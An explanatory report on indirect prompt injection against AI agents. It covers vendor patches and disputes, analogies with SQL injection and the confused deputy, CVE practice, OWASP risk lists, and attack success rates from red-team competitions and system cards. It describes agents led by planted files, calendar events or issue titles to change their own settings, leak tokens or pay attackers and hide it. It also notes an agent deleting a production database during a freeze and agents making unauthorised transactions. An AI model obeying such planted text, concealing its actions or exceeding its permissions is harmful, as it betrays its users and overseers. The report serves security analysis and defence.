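| Copilot | Unapproved changes to the setting that removes confirmations | Planted text that influences the model, and a bypass that needed a second fix |
| Cursor | Unapproved creation of connector settings | Planted text that influences the edits the model proposes |
| Cline | The job with a shell, the shared storage and the long-lived token | The same risk in any project that gives a shell to an agent reading strangers' issues |
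| Git settings | The automatic helper command, in agents with a working patch | Unpatched agents, but no problem specific to language models |
| AGENTS.md in Downloads | The malicious package, which npm removed | Agents that obey an instruction file whoever wrote it |

GitHub's research supports the entries about planted text. The Stack reports that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested Copilot's agent with several models in 2025 and found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant. He could still trick it reliably, and concluded that people had to keep monitoring what the model did. Newer models may well resist his tests better, but the attack on Claude Code in Forever's tests succeeded more than a year later.

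Forever goes further and says that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Forever sells monitoring for agents, so it has a commercial interest in problems that patches can't solve. It is right that the agents are designed to follow these files. But Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there. OpenAI could exclude that folder, or have the harness ask again when a new instruction file appears. Either company could also require approval before an agent changes its own settings, much as Embrace The Red recommended for Copilot in 2025. As of 2 November 2026, neither company had publicly responded to Forever's findings.

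## Whether this is a new class of bug

The Git flaws that Manifold found were ordinary bugs, and a developer could point to the code that needed changing. The bug is harder to locate when an agent obeys an instruction file that a stranger left in a folder, because the agent's makers wanted it to obey such files. The case for calling prompt injection a new class of defect rests on four premises:

1. Earlier injection attacks make a program treat data as code in a formal language, such as the database language SQL.
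2. Developers can separate data from code in such a language, and software then enforces the boundary on every input.
3. A language model has no equivalent boundary between text it should obey and text it should only read.
4. An agent adds its user's authority to whatever the model chooses to do.

If all four are true, an attacker can cause harm while the model, the harness and every connector work as their makers intended.

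The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a version of this argument in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, warns that many security professionals assume the two attacks are alike and so choose the wrong defences.

Because of the name, it was easy to assume that prompt injection resembled SQL injection. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* covered an earlier warning from the same agency. Steve Wilson founded the list of top risks for language model applications at OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. He told ReversingLabs that prompt injection at first felt comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid with enough care, but he now considers prompt injection unavoidable.

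### SQL injection

Suppose Ruth's company keeps its contacts in a database, and a web page lets staff look up a phone number by name. A careless developer might build the query by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT phone FROM contacts WHERE name = '" + typed_name + "'"
```

If Ruth types Tom, the database receives a sensible query:

```
SELECT phone FROM contacts WHERE name = 'Tom'
```

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. If she types O'Brien, the database receives this:

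```
SELECT phone FROM contacts WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
```

The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name, tries to interpret the remaining letters as SQL and reports an error. Ruth ended the name early by accident, but an attacker can do so deliberately and add valid SQL that returns every row or changes the records.

A parameterised query sends the code and the value separately:

```
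SELECT phone FROM contacts WHERE name = ?
Value: O'Brien
```

The database analyses the query while the question mark is still an empty slot, so the query's structure is already fixed: look in one table and compare one column with one value. The database then fills the slot. No value can change that structure, so the developer doesn't have to predict what attackers will type.

David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. A prompt has no equivalent of the question mark to hold the CV. The developer can put markers around the CV and train the model to respect them, but the model processes the markers and the CV in the same way, by predicting the next token from all the text so far. This account fits the experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which the style of a passage affected a model's internal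 activations more than the passage's role label did.

Parameters prevent a value from being run as code, but they don't check whether the value is true. A parameterised query would store the false account number from Ruth's invoice without error, so an exact equivalent for language models would still leave that fraud possible.

### Cross-site scripting and phishing

Cross-site scripting resembles an attack on an agent more closely than SQL injection does, because it uses a victim's authority. For example, an attacker posts a comment containing a small program on a website. When another visitor opens the page, the browser runs the program as if the site had supplied it, with access to that visitor's logged-in session. Like a malicious calendar event, the comment can stay on the page until the right person looks at it.

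The usual remedy is output encoding. Before displaying a comment, the site replaces characters that have a special meaning in a web page with codes that only display them. Respan, which sells software for developing AI applications, explains that this works because browsers distinguish markup from text, much as databases distinguish commands from values. The method is effective if developers apply the right encoding in each part of a page, which they sometimes forget to do.

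Phishing has no such method. The attacker writes to a person in ordinary language and pretends to be a bank or a colleague. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes hackers who disguise malicious inputs as legitimate prompts, which is close to phishing with a model as the reader. Employers train their staff to be suspicious and also limit the damage one deceived person can do, for instance by requiring a second signature on large payments.

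| Attack | What goes wrong | Whose authority the attacker uses | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A database runs part of a value as code | The web application's | Parameterised queries |
| Cross-site scripting | A browser runs part of a comment as code | The logged-in visitor's | Output encoding |
| Phishing | A person believes a false message | That person's | Training, and limits on what one person can do |
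| Indirect prompt injection | A model follows a stranger's text | The agent's user's | Training, and limits on what the agent can do |

Phishing is the better guide to defence, but it differs from prompt injection in who is responsible for the weakness. A bookkeeper's gullibility is not a software bug, but when a company sells software that reads messages from strangers and makes payments, the company is responsible for how easily those messages can fool the software.

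### The confused deputy

The oldest objection to calling this a new class of bug comes from an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The software architect Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, so Tymshare gave it permission to save them in a system directory. That directory also held the company's billing records.

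One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy found no faulty line of code. The part of the compiler that wrote debugging output "was correct" when written, and became wrong only when someone added a permission for a different purpose. The compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a particular file. The LayerX test has the same structure, since a calendar connector became dangerous when the user added an extension that could run commands.

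Hardy also considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse names in the system directory, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but then programmers would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

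Hardy's preferred solution was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A customer with no right to change the billing file would not have a capability for that file, so they could not give one to the compiler. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) argues that agents will produce confusable deputies at "superhuman rates" and that capabilities are the remedy.

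This objection succeeds against any claim that borrowed authority, or harm without a defective component, is new. Hardy described both problems decades before anyone built an agent on a language model. The objection is weaker against the premise about the missing boundary, because Hardy's compiler always treated file names as data rather than instructions. Its only error was in which permission it applied, and a capability removes that error completely.

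Suppose Ruth's assistant holds a capability for her wallet. The assistant still has to decide when to use that capability, and a stranger's email can influence the decision. A narrower capability, good for one payment to one account, would be much safer. But if the assistant takes the account number from an attacker's invoice, the attacker still chooses where the money goes. David C similarly argues that developers can repair a classic confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable".

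*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, helps to explain how prompt injection differs from the older confused deputy problem. It defines mathematically when a program is free of confused deputy attacks and relates this to information-flow integrity, which means that untrusted inputs do not influence trusted results. A language model can't provide that integrity by itself, because anything in its context may influence anything it writes.

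One proposal, which David C credits to a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, applies Tymshare's choice of authorities to agents. It says that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a supplier's email could then do only what Ruth would let the supplier do directly. It couldn't use her wallet, but it also couldn't add the supplier's meeting to her calendar unless Ruth lets suppliers write there. Users would have to give up some of the tasks they bought the assistant for, or find another way to approve them.

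### Too much permission

Many practitioners think the fault lies in what the agent can do, regardless of how the model handles text. OWASP calls this *excessive agency*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the main causes are too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. On this view, Cline's error was to give a shell to a job that sorted issues filed by strangers. The model's response to a malicious issue title was foreseeable, and Cline could have prevented the harm by removing the shell, which the job didn't need.

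Dave Hayes, a vice president at the identity company FusionAuth, told ReversingLabs that nobody can guarantee a model won't be fooled, but its permissions can be fixed and predictable even though its output isn't. He argued that if a fooled agent can reach only one record, the company has a minor event to log rather than a breach.

Hayes is right about where a developer's effort will do the most good, and cases like Cline's weaken the claim that everyone involved did their job properly. But excessive permission doesn't explain every case, because some attacks misuse permissions that the job requires. In Miggo's attack on Gemini, the assistant read events and created one, which is close to the minimum for a calendar assistant that does more than answer questions. Ruth's assistant, also attacked this way, needed permission to pay an invoice because she had asked it to pay one.

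Restrictions designed for people can also work badly for agents. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports examples that Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher and OWASP contributor, gave at a conference. In some attacks, a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it already included every command the agent needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox.

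Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the emphasis on permissions. He told ReversingLabs that an agent needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve behaviour in advance when the agent generates it anew on each run. He is right about behaviour, but a developer can still set permissions in advance, for example by never giving the agent a key to the payment system. His argument for self-repair also assumes that an attacker has not already misled the agent.

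### Whether models can learn to resist

People have no formal boundary between instructions and data either. A bookkeeper who receives a letter about a supplier's new bank account has to judge whether it is genuine, and sometimes gets it wrong. Businesses survive because bookkeepers learn to recognise common frauds and because they can afford most of the mistakes that remain. If a model became more careful than a good bookkeeper, it might not matter much that it has nothing like a parameterised query.

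The four premises don't rule this out. Developers already train models to give instructions priority over similar text in data, and newer models may resist far more attacks than older ones. That resistance may be enough for an agent that orders stationery within a small monthly budget.

Training still doesn't create the missing boundary between instructions and data. A parameterised query blocks SQL injection even when the input is new, while a trained model resists an unfamiliar attack only if its training generalises. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every mitigation "lowers probability without reaching zero".

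The comparison with a bookkeeper also makes the model look safer than it is. An attacker trying to deceive a bookkeeper gets few attempts, and a failed one may alert the whole office. But anyone can buy the same agent and test attacks in private, as Zenity's researchers did when they sent revised invitations to their own test account. A text that works on one copy will often work on others, since thousands of users may rely on the same model.

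Wilson goes further and says attackers' methods are improving faster than models learn to detect them. He cites no measurement, and this argument does not depend on the claim. David C is more cautious, writing of "current" language models and a "good chance" that developers will never fully solve the problem. The claim that a model has no boundary is a finding about today's models, and a different design could make it false.

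### Whether a design can restore the boundary

SQL also had no safe boundary between commands and data when developers built queries by joining text. A user's name and the command around it reached the database as one string, until developers used parameters to send them separately. On this view, prompt injection is where SQL injection was before most developers used parameters. The harness, the software that runs the model, could keep instructions and data separate even if the model can't. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, attempts this.

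David C would agree with much of this, and cites that research in recommending protections that don't depend on a language model's judgement. The NCSC argument is aimed mainly at developers who hope to fix the problem inside the model or buy a filter that removes it. OWASP's 2026 document, quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), likewise advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and make the surrounding system safe.

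A successful design would weaken the conclusion drawn from the premise about models, though the premise itself would still hold. If an agent's maker could have chosen an architecture that kept strangers' text away from the payment tool, the claim that nobody made a mistake is no longer convincing. The agent would have a design flaw, even if its code implemented the design correctly.

Such a boundary between instructions and data has two drawbacks that parameters don't. A customer's name never has to determine which query a database runs, but a user may want an agent to read a to-do list and carry out the tasks on it. The boundary would block that use along with the attack. The value in the protected channel may also be false, as with the invoice.

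The new element is therefore fairly small. Attackers were misusing other people's authority and deceiving people long before agents existed. With agents, they can also manipulate software using ordinary language in any text it reads, and developers have no rule that blocks every attempt. This differs enough from SQL injection to need different defences, so "new class of vulnerability" is a reasonable label, though a poor excuse for giving an agent shell access.

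### CVEs and advisories

Whatever they call the defect, companies have to decide what to do with a report of it. A software flaw usually gets a fix, a public advisory and a CVE identifier, and several prompt injection flaws have been handled this way. The flaws in GitHub Copilot and Cursor that let planted text change settings both have CVEs. So does EchoLeak, a flaw that allowed zero-click data theft through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

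The Next Web reports that, by contrast, none of the vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE for the Comment and Control attacks on three GitHub agents, although all three paid Guan, the researcher. GitHub, which eventually paid $500, had dismissed its case as a known issue but also said, somewhat inconsistently, that it "could not reproduce" it.

The Next Web places such flaws in a "grey zone" because they come more from a model's behaviour than from a mistake in code, and the available mitigations are partial. This view has some merit. A CVE record normally identifies a product and the versions affected. If a company retrains a model that it runs on its own servers, users have nothing to install, and an attack may succeed less often but still work in every version.

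That doesn't explain the silence about Comment and Control. As The Next Web points out, users who stayed on older versions of these tools might never learn that they were at risk. They needed a warning whether or not the flaw was strictly a "bug", because a thief can do the same damage with a stolen GitHub token either way.

Anthropic handled a later case more conventionally. After researchers presented flaws in coding agents in August 2026, the company released several patches for Claude Code and assigned CVE-2026-54316, according to Underhill. A company can evidently assign an identifier to a prompt injection when it chooses to. This is probably easiest when it can change the harness, because the change produces a numbered version that users can check.

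ThreatCluster reposted a press commentary that accuses AI companies of calling flaws in their systems "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk". These descriptions can be accurate, but they don't settle whether a system should be changed. Tymshare's compiler also behaved as designed when it destroyed the bills, and Tymshare still changed its system.

### Severity scores

Severity scores are assigned no more consistently than CVEs. Anthropic raised its score for Guan's attack after learning that it could also steal GitHub tokens. But Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw rated 9.4 out of 10, which suggests that the payment had little to do with how much damage the company thought the flaw could do.

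The harm from an injection also depends heavily on which tools the user has connected to the agent and what they allow it to do. A severity score usually describes a flaw in one product, but the same malicious calendar event might only spoil a summary for one user and run a program for another. LayerX's score of 10 applied to an agent with a tool that could run commands without the user's approval, and would not make sense for an agent that could only display a calendar.

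The severity of an ordinary bug in an agent can also depend on how much the user lets the agent do alone. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes Manifold's discovery that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, did not check whether a click came from the user. Another extension could fake a click and start any of nine built-in tasks, including some that read the user's email and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high by default and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode. The flaw has a conventional fix, and exploiting it doesn't require the model to misunderstand anything.

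### OWASP's two lists

OWASP publishes one list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models and another for agents. According to Invicti, the first covers a model used as a component in an application, while the second covers a model that takes actions and has tools and a memory. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the second list and gave examples for most of its categories.

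| Code | Category | OWASP's example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | The coding assistant Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials, with no named case |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An attack through GitHub's MCP server |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | A flaw in the agent AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | An attack on Gemini's memory |
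| ASI07 | Insecure communication between agents | Forged messages, with no named case |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | False signals in automated pipelines, with no named case |
| ASI09 | Exploitation of human trust in agents | Persuasive explanations, with no named case |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent from the coding company Replit |

The categories overlap because some describe how an attack begins and others describe what it does. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes goal hijack as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives or decisions. The LayerX test fits that description, but it also involved misusing a legitimate tool and executing unexpected code. A security team can use the list to check that it has considered each danger, but not to count separate kinds of bug.

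Cycode calls the ten risks "unique" to autonomous agents, which is too strong, because programs leaked credentials and installed poisoned packages long before agents did. Not every category requires an attacker, either. Cycode says Replit's agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the system. The deletion was unauthorised, but it is not evidence about prompt injection.

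The other list, for language model applications, puts prompt injection first in its August 2026 edition, as earlier editions did. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says it tested experts' rankings against real incidents. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the data consisted of 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The experts' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

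Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard against injection that few clean cases reach a public database. That is possible, but the low count can't confirm it, since incidents would also be rare if attackers seldom tried prompt injection.

Disclosure practice is another possible explanation. If vendors pay for reports and publish nothing, those cases won't appear in vulnerability databases. People who record a case may classify it by its result, such as data theft or unexpected code execution, especially when the advisory treats the injection as a separate problem, as Cursor's did. OWASP's decision to rank prompt injection first therefore mostly reflects expert judgement, and the incident record is too incomplete to show that the experts are wrong.

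Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, says in OWASP's announcement that the vote and the incident data agree most clearly on this category. Invicti says so too, but elsewhere says the vote and the data fully agree only on disclosure of sensitive information. Zenity sells controls for agents, but the NCSC shares Bargury's conclusion that developers should limit what a fooled agent can reach.

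### Who has to act

A model maker can train a model to resist injected instructions and publish which attacks still work, but it can't foresee every tool developers will attach. The company that makes the harness can decide which calls need approval and which files the agent may read. Often one company makes both the model and the harness. Anthropic, for example, makes Claude and Claude Code, so it can't leave those decisions to another company.

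A flaw reported by Microsoft shows how the work of preventing these attacks is split between the vendor and the people who set up a workflow. An attacker's text on GitHub could lead Claude Code to read a system file that exposed an automated job's secret keys. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128. Microsoft also told defenders to treat any AI workflow as high-risk if it processes untrusted GitHub content and can reach secrets, read files or communicate externally. The patch protected one group of files, but only the people who set up a workflow could decide whether it needed the keys.

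Connector makers have received less attention in these disputes. The maker of a calendar connector could pass on who wrote each event, so that the harness can treat Ruth's own entries differently from a stranger's, though this wouldn't make every event safe. The maker of a tool that runs commands could offer a few fixed operations instead of a general shell. Neither maker would be responsible for what the other's product does, so LayerX's researcher wanted companies to agree on their duties in advance.

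Users decide which connectors to combine, and a user who turns off every confirmation has accepted some of the risk. But users are in the worst position to judge that risk, because they can't see the full context and usually don't know whether a connector returns text from strangers. In guidance written mainly for developers and whoever owns the risk in an organisation, David C says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

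The history of SQL injection supports giving most of the security work to the companies that build the products. Attacks began in the 1990s and, by David C's account, peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on unprotected databases. They declined after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults and methods. Database software could already separate values from commands, but this protection became common only when developers got it by default.

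## How often attacks succeed and how often they are tried

Developers have no method that blocks prompt injection on every input, as they do for SQL injection. The companies that sell agents instead publish *attack success rates*, which are easy to misread. Anthropic's tests of one model in July 2026 gave two correct rates for coding tasks, 0.56% and 33%, depending on the counting method.

### Attempts, scenarios and repeated tries

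A tester normally starts with a set of scenarios. Each has an ordinary task for the agent, a place where the attacker's text will appear, and a harmful action that the attacker wants. For example, Ruth's assistant might have to summarise her inbox while one of the emails tries to make it forward her calendar to a stranger. The tester tries many attack texts in each scenario and can report the results in several ways:

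- The *per-attempt rate* is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts.
- The *per-scenario rate* is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.
- The *rate within k attempts* is the chance that at least one of k attempts on a scenario succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the rate within k attempts would be:

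1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% over 10 attempts and 63% over 100. A per-scenario success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts per scenario.

Which count matters depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. An attacker who sends one invitation to a stranger's calendar gets one attempt, but one who buys the same agent and practises on it in private, as Zenity's researchers did with Comet, can try many times and needs only one text that works.

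### The Gray Swan competition

One large set of attempts comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The competition lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States took part in the project, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's design and results.

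The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reported these results in March 2026.

Dziemian and colleagues calculated those percentages by dividing successes by all attempts. Participants could try a text, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, so the same 8,648 successes make up 12.8% of submissions. Dividing by all attempts is fairer because it includes failures that participants didn't submit, but it also includes beginners' experiments, which lowered the published rate.

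In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the attacker's action and a second judge, itself a model, found that the final reply concealed what had happened. Concealment matters because most users read only that reply. But if Ruth's assistant pays a thief and reports the payment in its reply, the money is still gone. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, nearly twice its official attack success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, fewer than a quarter of the attacks that produced the harmful action also met the concealment requirement.

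In other respects the rules favoured the attackers. They could read the whole conversation before their text appeared, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. A stranger who writes to Ruth's calendar does not know what she will ask her assistant or which other tools it has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results "an upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability" rather than an estimate of how often real attacks work. "Single-turn" means the attacker could not follow up after seeing the agent's reply.

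That is fair as a bound on what attackers know, but less convincing as a bound on what a skilled attacker can do. The rate is an average over everyone who took part, and a small number of participants produced a large share of the attacks. A real attacker can also choose a text that works better than average. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Finding a text that beat Claude Opus 4.5 took about 200 attempts on average, but once found, such a text worked far more than 0.5% of the time.

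Attacks that work on the strongest model also tend to work on others. The researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model in the competition and two more. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model a target uses can therefore start with a text that works on the strongest one.

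The best result looks much worse when counted by scenario. Of the 37 scenarios in the published results, Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant pace against every model, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

Success rates varied somewhat by type of agent. Attempts succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that called tools, 3.13% against agents that operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% against coding agents. The researchers suggest that the rate was lowest for coding agents because their scenarios used transcripts from real coding tools, which may resemble the models' safety training. The correlation between success rates and scores on a hard science exam was weak and not statistically significant, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the safest.

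All 13 models are now at least a generation old, and most ran without extended reasoning. Their absolute rates are a poor guide to agents on sale in December 2026, but the gap between per-attempt and per-scenario rates persists in tests of newer models.

### Claude Opus 5 and fifteen attempts

Gray Swan and its partners have since built the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark from a later round, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports how often an attacker would succeed with one attempt and within 15. The last column below shows the 15-attempt rate predicted from the single-attempt rate, using the formula for independent attempts.

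| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 against Opus 5 would be 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. The reported figure is lower, and rounding can't explain the difference. Even a true single-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

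The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If 27 of the 28 were impossible to attack and each attempt on the last one had a 5.6% chance of success, the average over all 28 would be 0.2%. At least one of fifteen attempts on the weak scenario would succeed 58% of the time, which averages to 2.1% over the 28 scenarios, very close to the reported rate. This example is invented, and the real successes may be less concentrated, but it shows that an average of 2% is compatible with a task on which an attacker who keeps trying usually succeeds. Ruth can't tell from the average whether paying invoices is such a task.

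The assumption that attempts are independent fits GPT-5.6 Sol's results even less well. Its attack success rate on a single attempt was 3.1%, higher than Opus 5's after 15 attempts, but repeated attempts added only about half as much as the formula predicts. Most attacks probably worked in some of Sol's scenarios and almost none in others.

Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate of any model Anthropic tested. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, and Luna, the smallest version of GPT-5.6, was at 43.9%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, some of which may have had safeguards on, so this difference didn't favour Claude. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate isn't directly comparable with the others because it was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks. Attacks kept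 because they had beaten it would be expected to work on it again.

### Coding, computer use and browsing

For other tests, Anthropic used an automated attacker called Shade, also made by Gray Swan, which improves its texts through search and trial and error. Shade made 200 attempts in each coding and computer-use scenario. In the browser test, the attacks came from professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking:

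| Setting | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | The same counts with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% and 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% and 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% and 0 of 129 |

Attacks succeed at almost the same rate per attempt in coding and computer use. Shade's 8,000 coding attempts produced about 45 successes across 13 scenarios, a third of the coding scenarios, while its 2,800 computer-use attempts produced about 15, all in one scenario. A developer could investigate that one scenario and perhaps fix it, but successes across 13 scenarios suggest a more general weakness. A buyer who saw only the per-attempt rates would think the two settings equally safe.

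The attack success rate for coding may also understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. Shade had learned to attack these scenarios on earlier models before Anthropic used it against the newest ones, so an attacker who trained against Opus 5 itself could do better.

Small differences between such counts mean little. Claude Mythos 5 failed in 11 coding scenarios with a safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them, and in 8 without it. Extra inspection is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack, so the increase is probably due to chance. Anthropic interprets a small rise in one of its computer-use results the same way, since it came from one more successful attack in 2,800 attempts.

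A model's rank in one setting doesn't carry over to another. On the IPI benchmark, Mythos 5 was close behind Opus 5. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time on Mythos 5 and 2.0% on Opus 5. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time, about eight times as often as on Opus 5. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 did best in that test, with attacks succeeding 0.93% of the time.

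### What zero out of 129 can show

The browser result with safeguards comes from auto mode, where Anthropic's software checks incoming text and outgoing tool calls. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios.

Zero successes in a sample don't imply a rate of zero. Suppose attacks could succeed in a share p of all the scenarios an agent might meet, and that Anthropic had drawn its 129 at random. The chance of seeing no success would then be (1 − p)^129, which is below 5% if p is more than about 2.3%. So the result is consistent with a perfect defence, but also with one that fails in one scenario out of 50.

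Ten attacks on the same page and the same task are too similar to count as ten separate pieces of evidence, so it would be a mistake to lower the limit to 0.23% by basing the calculation on the 1,290 individual attempts.

Anthropic selected the scenarios so that the agent would always see the attack, and it describes the attacks as high-quality. Both features make the test harder than ordinary browsing, where most pages are harmless, so the true rate in everyday use is probably far below 2.3%. But the 2.3% limit does not apply to methods that attackers have yet to invent, because the 129 scenarios cannot include them.

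Auto mode, rather than the model, seems to have provided most of the protection in this test. It also cut the attack success rate for Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero, and for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to a single success in 1,290 attempts. This is impressive for software that works with a fairly weak model. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but doesn't describe testers studying auto mode and rewriting their attacks to get past it, as a serious attacker would.

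The figures also leave out the many customers who use Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, without auto mode. Anthropic ran the test in Cowork, which always has at least the safeguard that inspects incoming text, but published rates only for the bare model and for auto mode. Customers with only that safeguard are presumably safer than the bare model's 3.70% suggests, but the published results don't show by how much.

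### Newer models, compared on the same test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacks from Gray Swan's collection succeeded against it 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's 8.5% can't be compared precisely with Opus 5's 2.0%, because the two companies ran different tests. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition, and Anthropic used 1,130 from one. OpenAI's set was probably harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% in OpenAI's report and 20.0% in Anthropic's. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested Claude without them. Each model can still be compared with Sol within the same report. Astra's attack success rate was about two-thirds lower than Sol's, and Opus 5's was nine-tenths lower.

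Three different quantities reported so far are 8.5%. They are Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack success rate per attempt in the competition, Astra's attack success rate within 15 attempts on a later set of attacks, and the share of browser scenarios in which bare Opus 5 failed at least once in ten attempts.

OpenAI also reports that in its own test, the share of indirect injections the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from about 38 in 1,000 to about 2. The attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and OpenAI trained Astra with the same approach, so Astra should do well against them. The Gray Swan result is better evidence because people outside OpenAI wrote those attacks, and it showed about a threefold improvement. That improvement is smaller partly because Gray Swan measured success within 15 attempts, a rate that falls more slowly than a single-attempt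 rate.

In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task could find a message board where planted messages encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% doesn't show how often Sol would follow such instructions in ordinary use.

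Agents can also make unauthorised calls without any prompt injection. OpenAI tested how often its models carried out unauthorised transactions in simulated office software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. With no rule about when to ask the user, Astra did so 6.8% of the time and Sol 38.0%. With a written policy on when to ask, which users get by default, the rates fell to 4.3% and 7.4%. OpenAI made the tasks hard on purpose, but even a 4.3% rate would worry most people whose agent has access to their wallet.

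Anthropic's newest models are harder to rank. In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its "most robust model to date" on the IPI benchmark. It released Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 but has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A result for Fable 5.2 is therefore some guide to Mythos 5.2.

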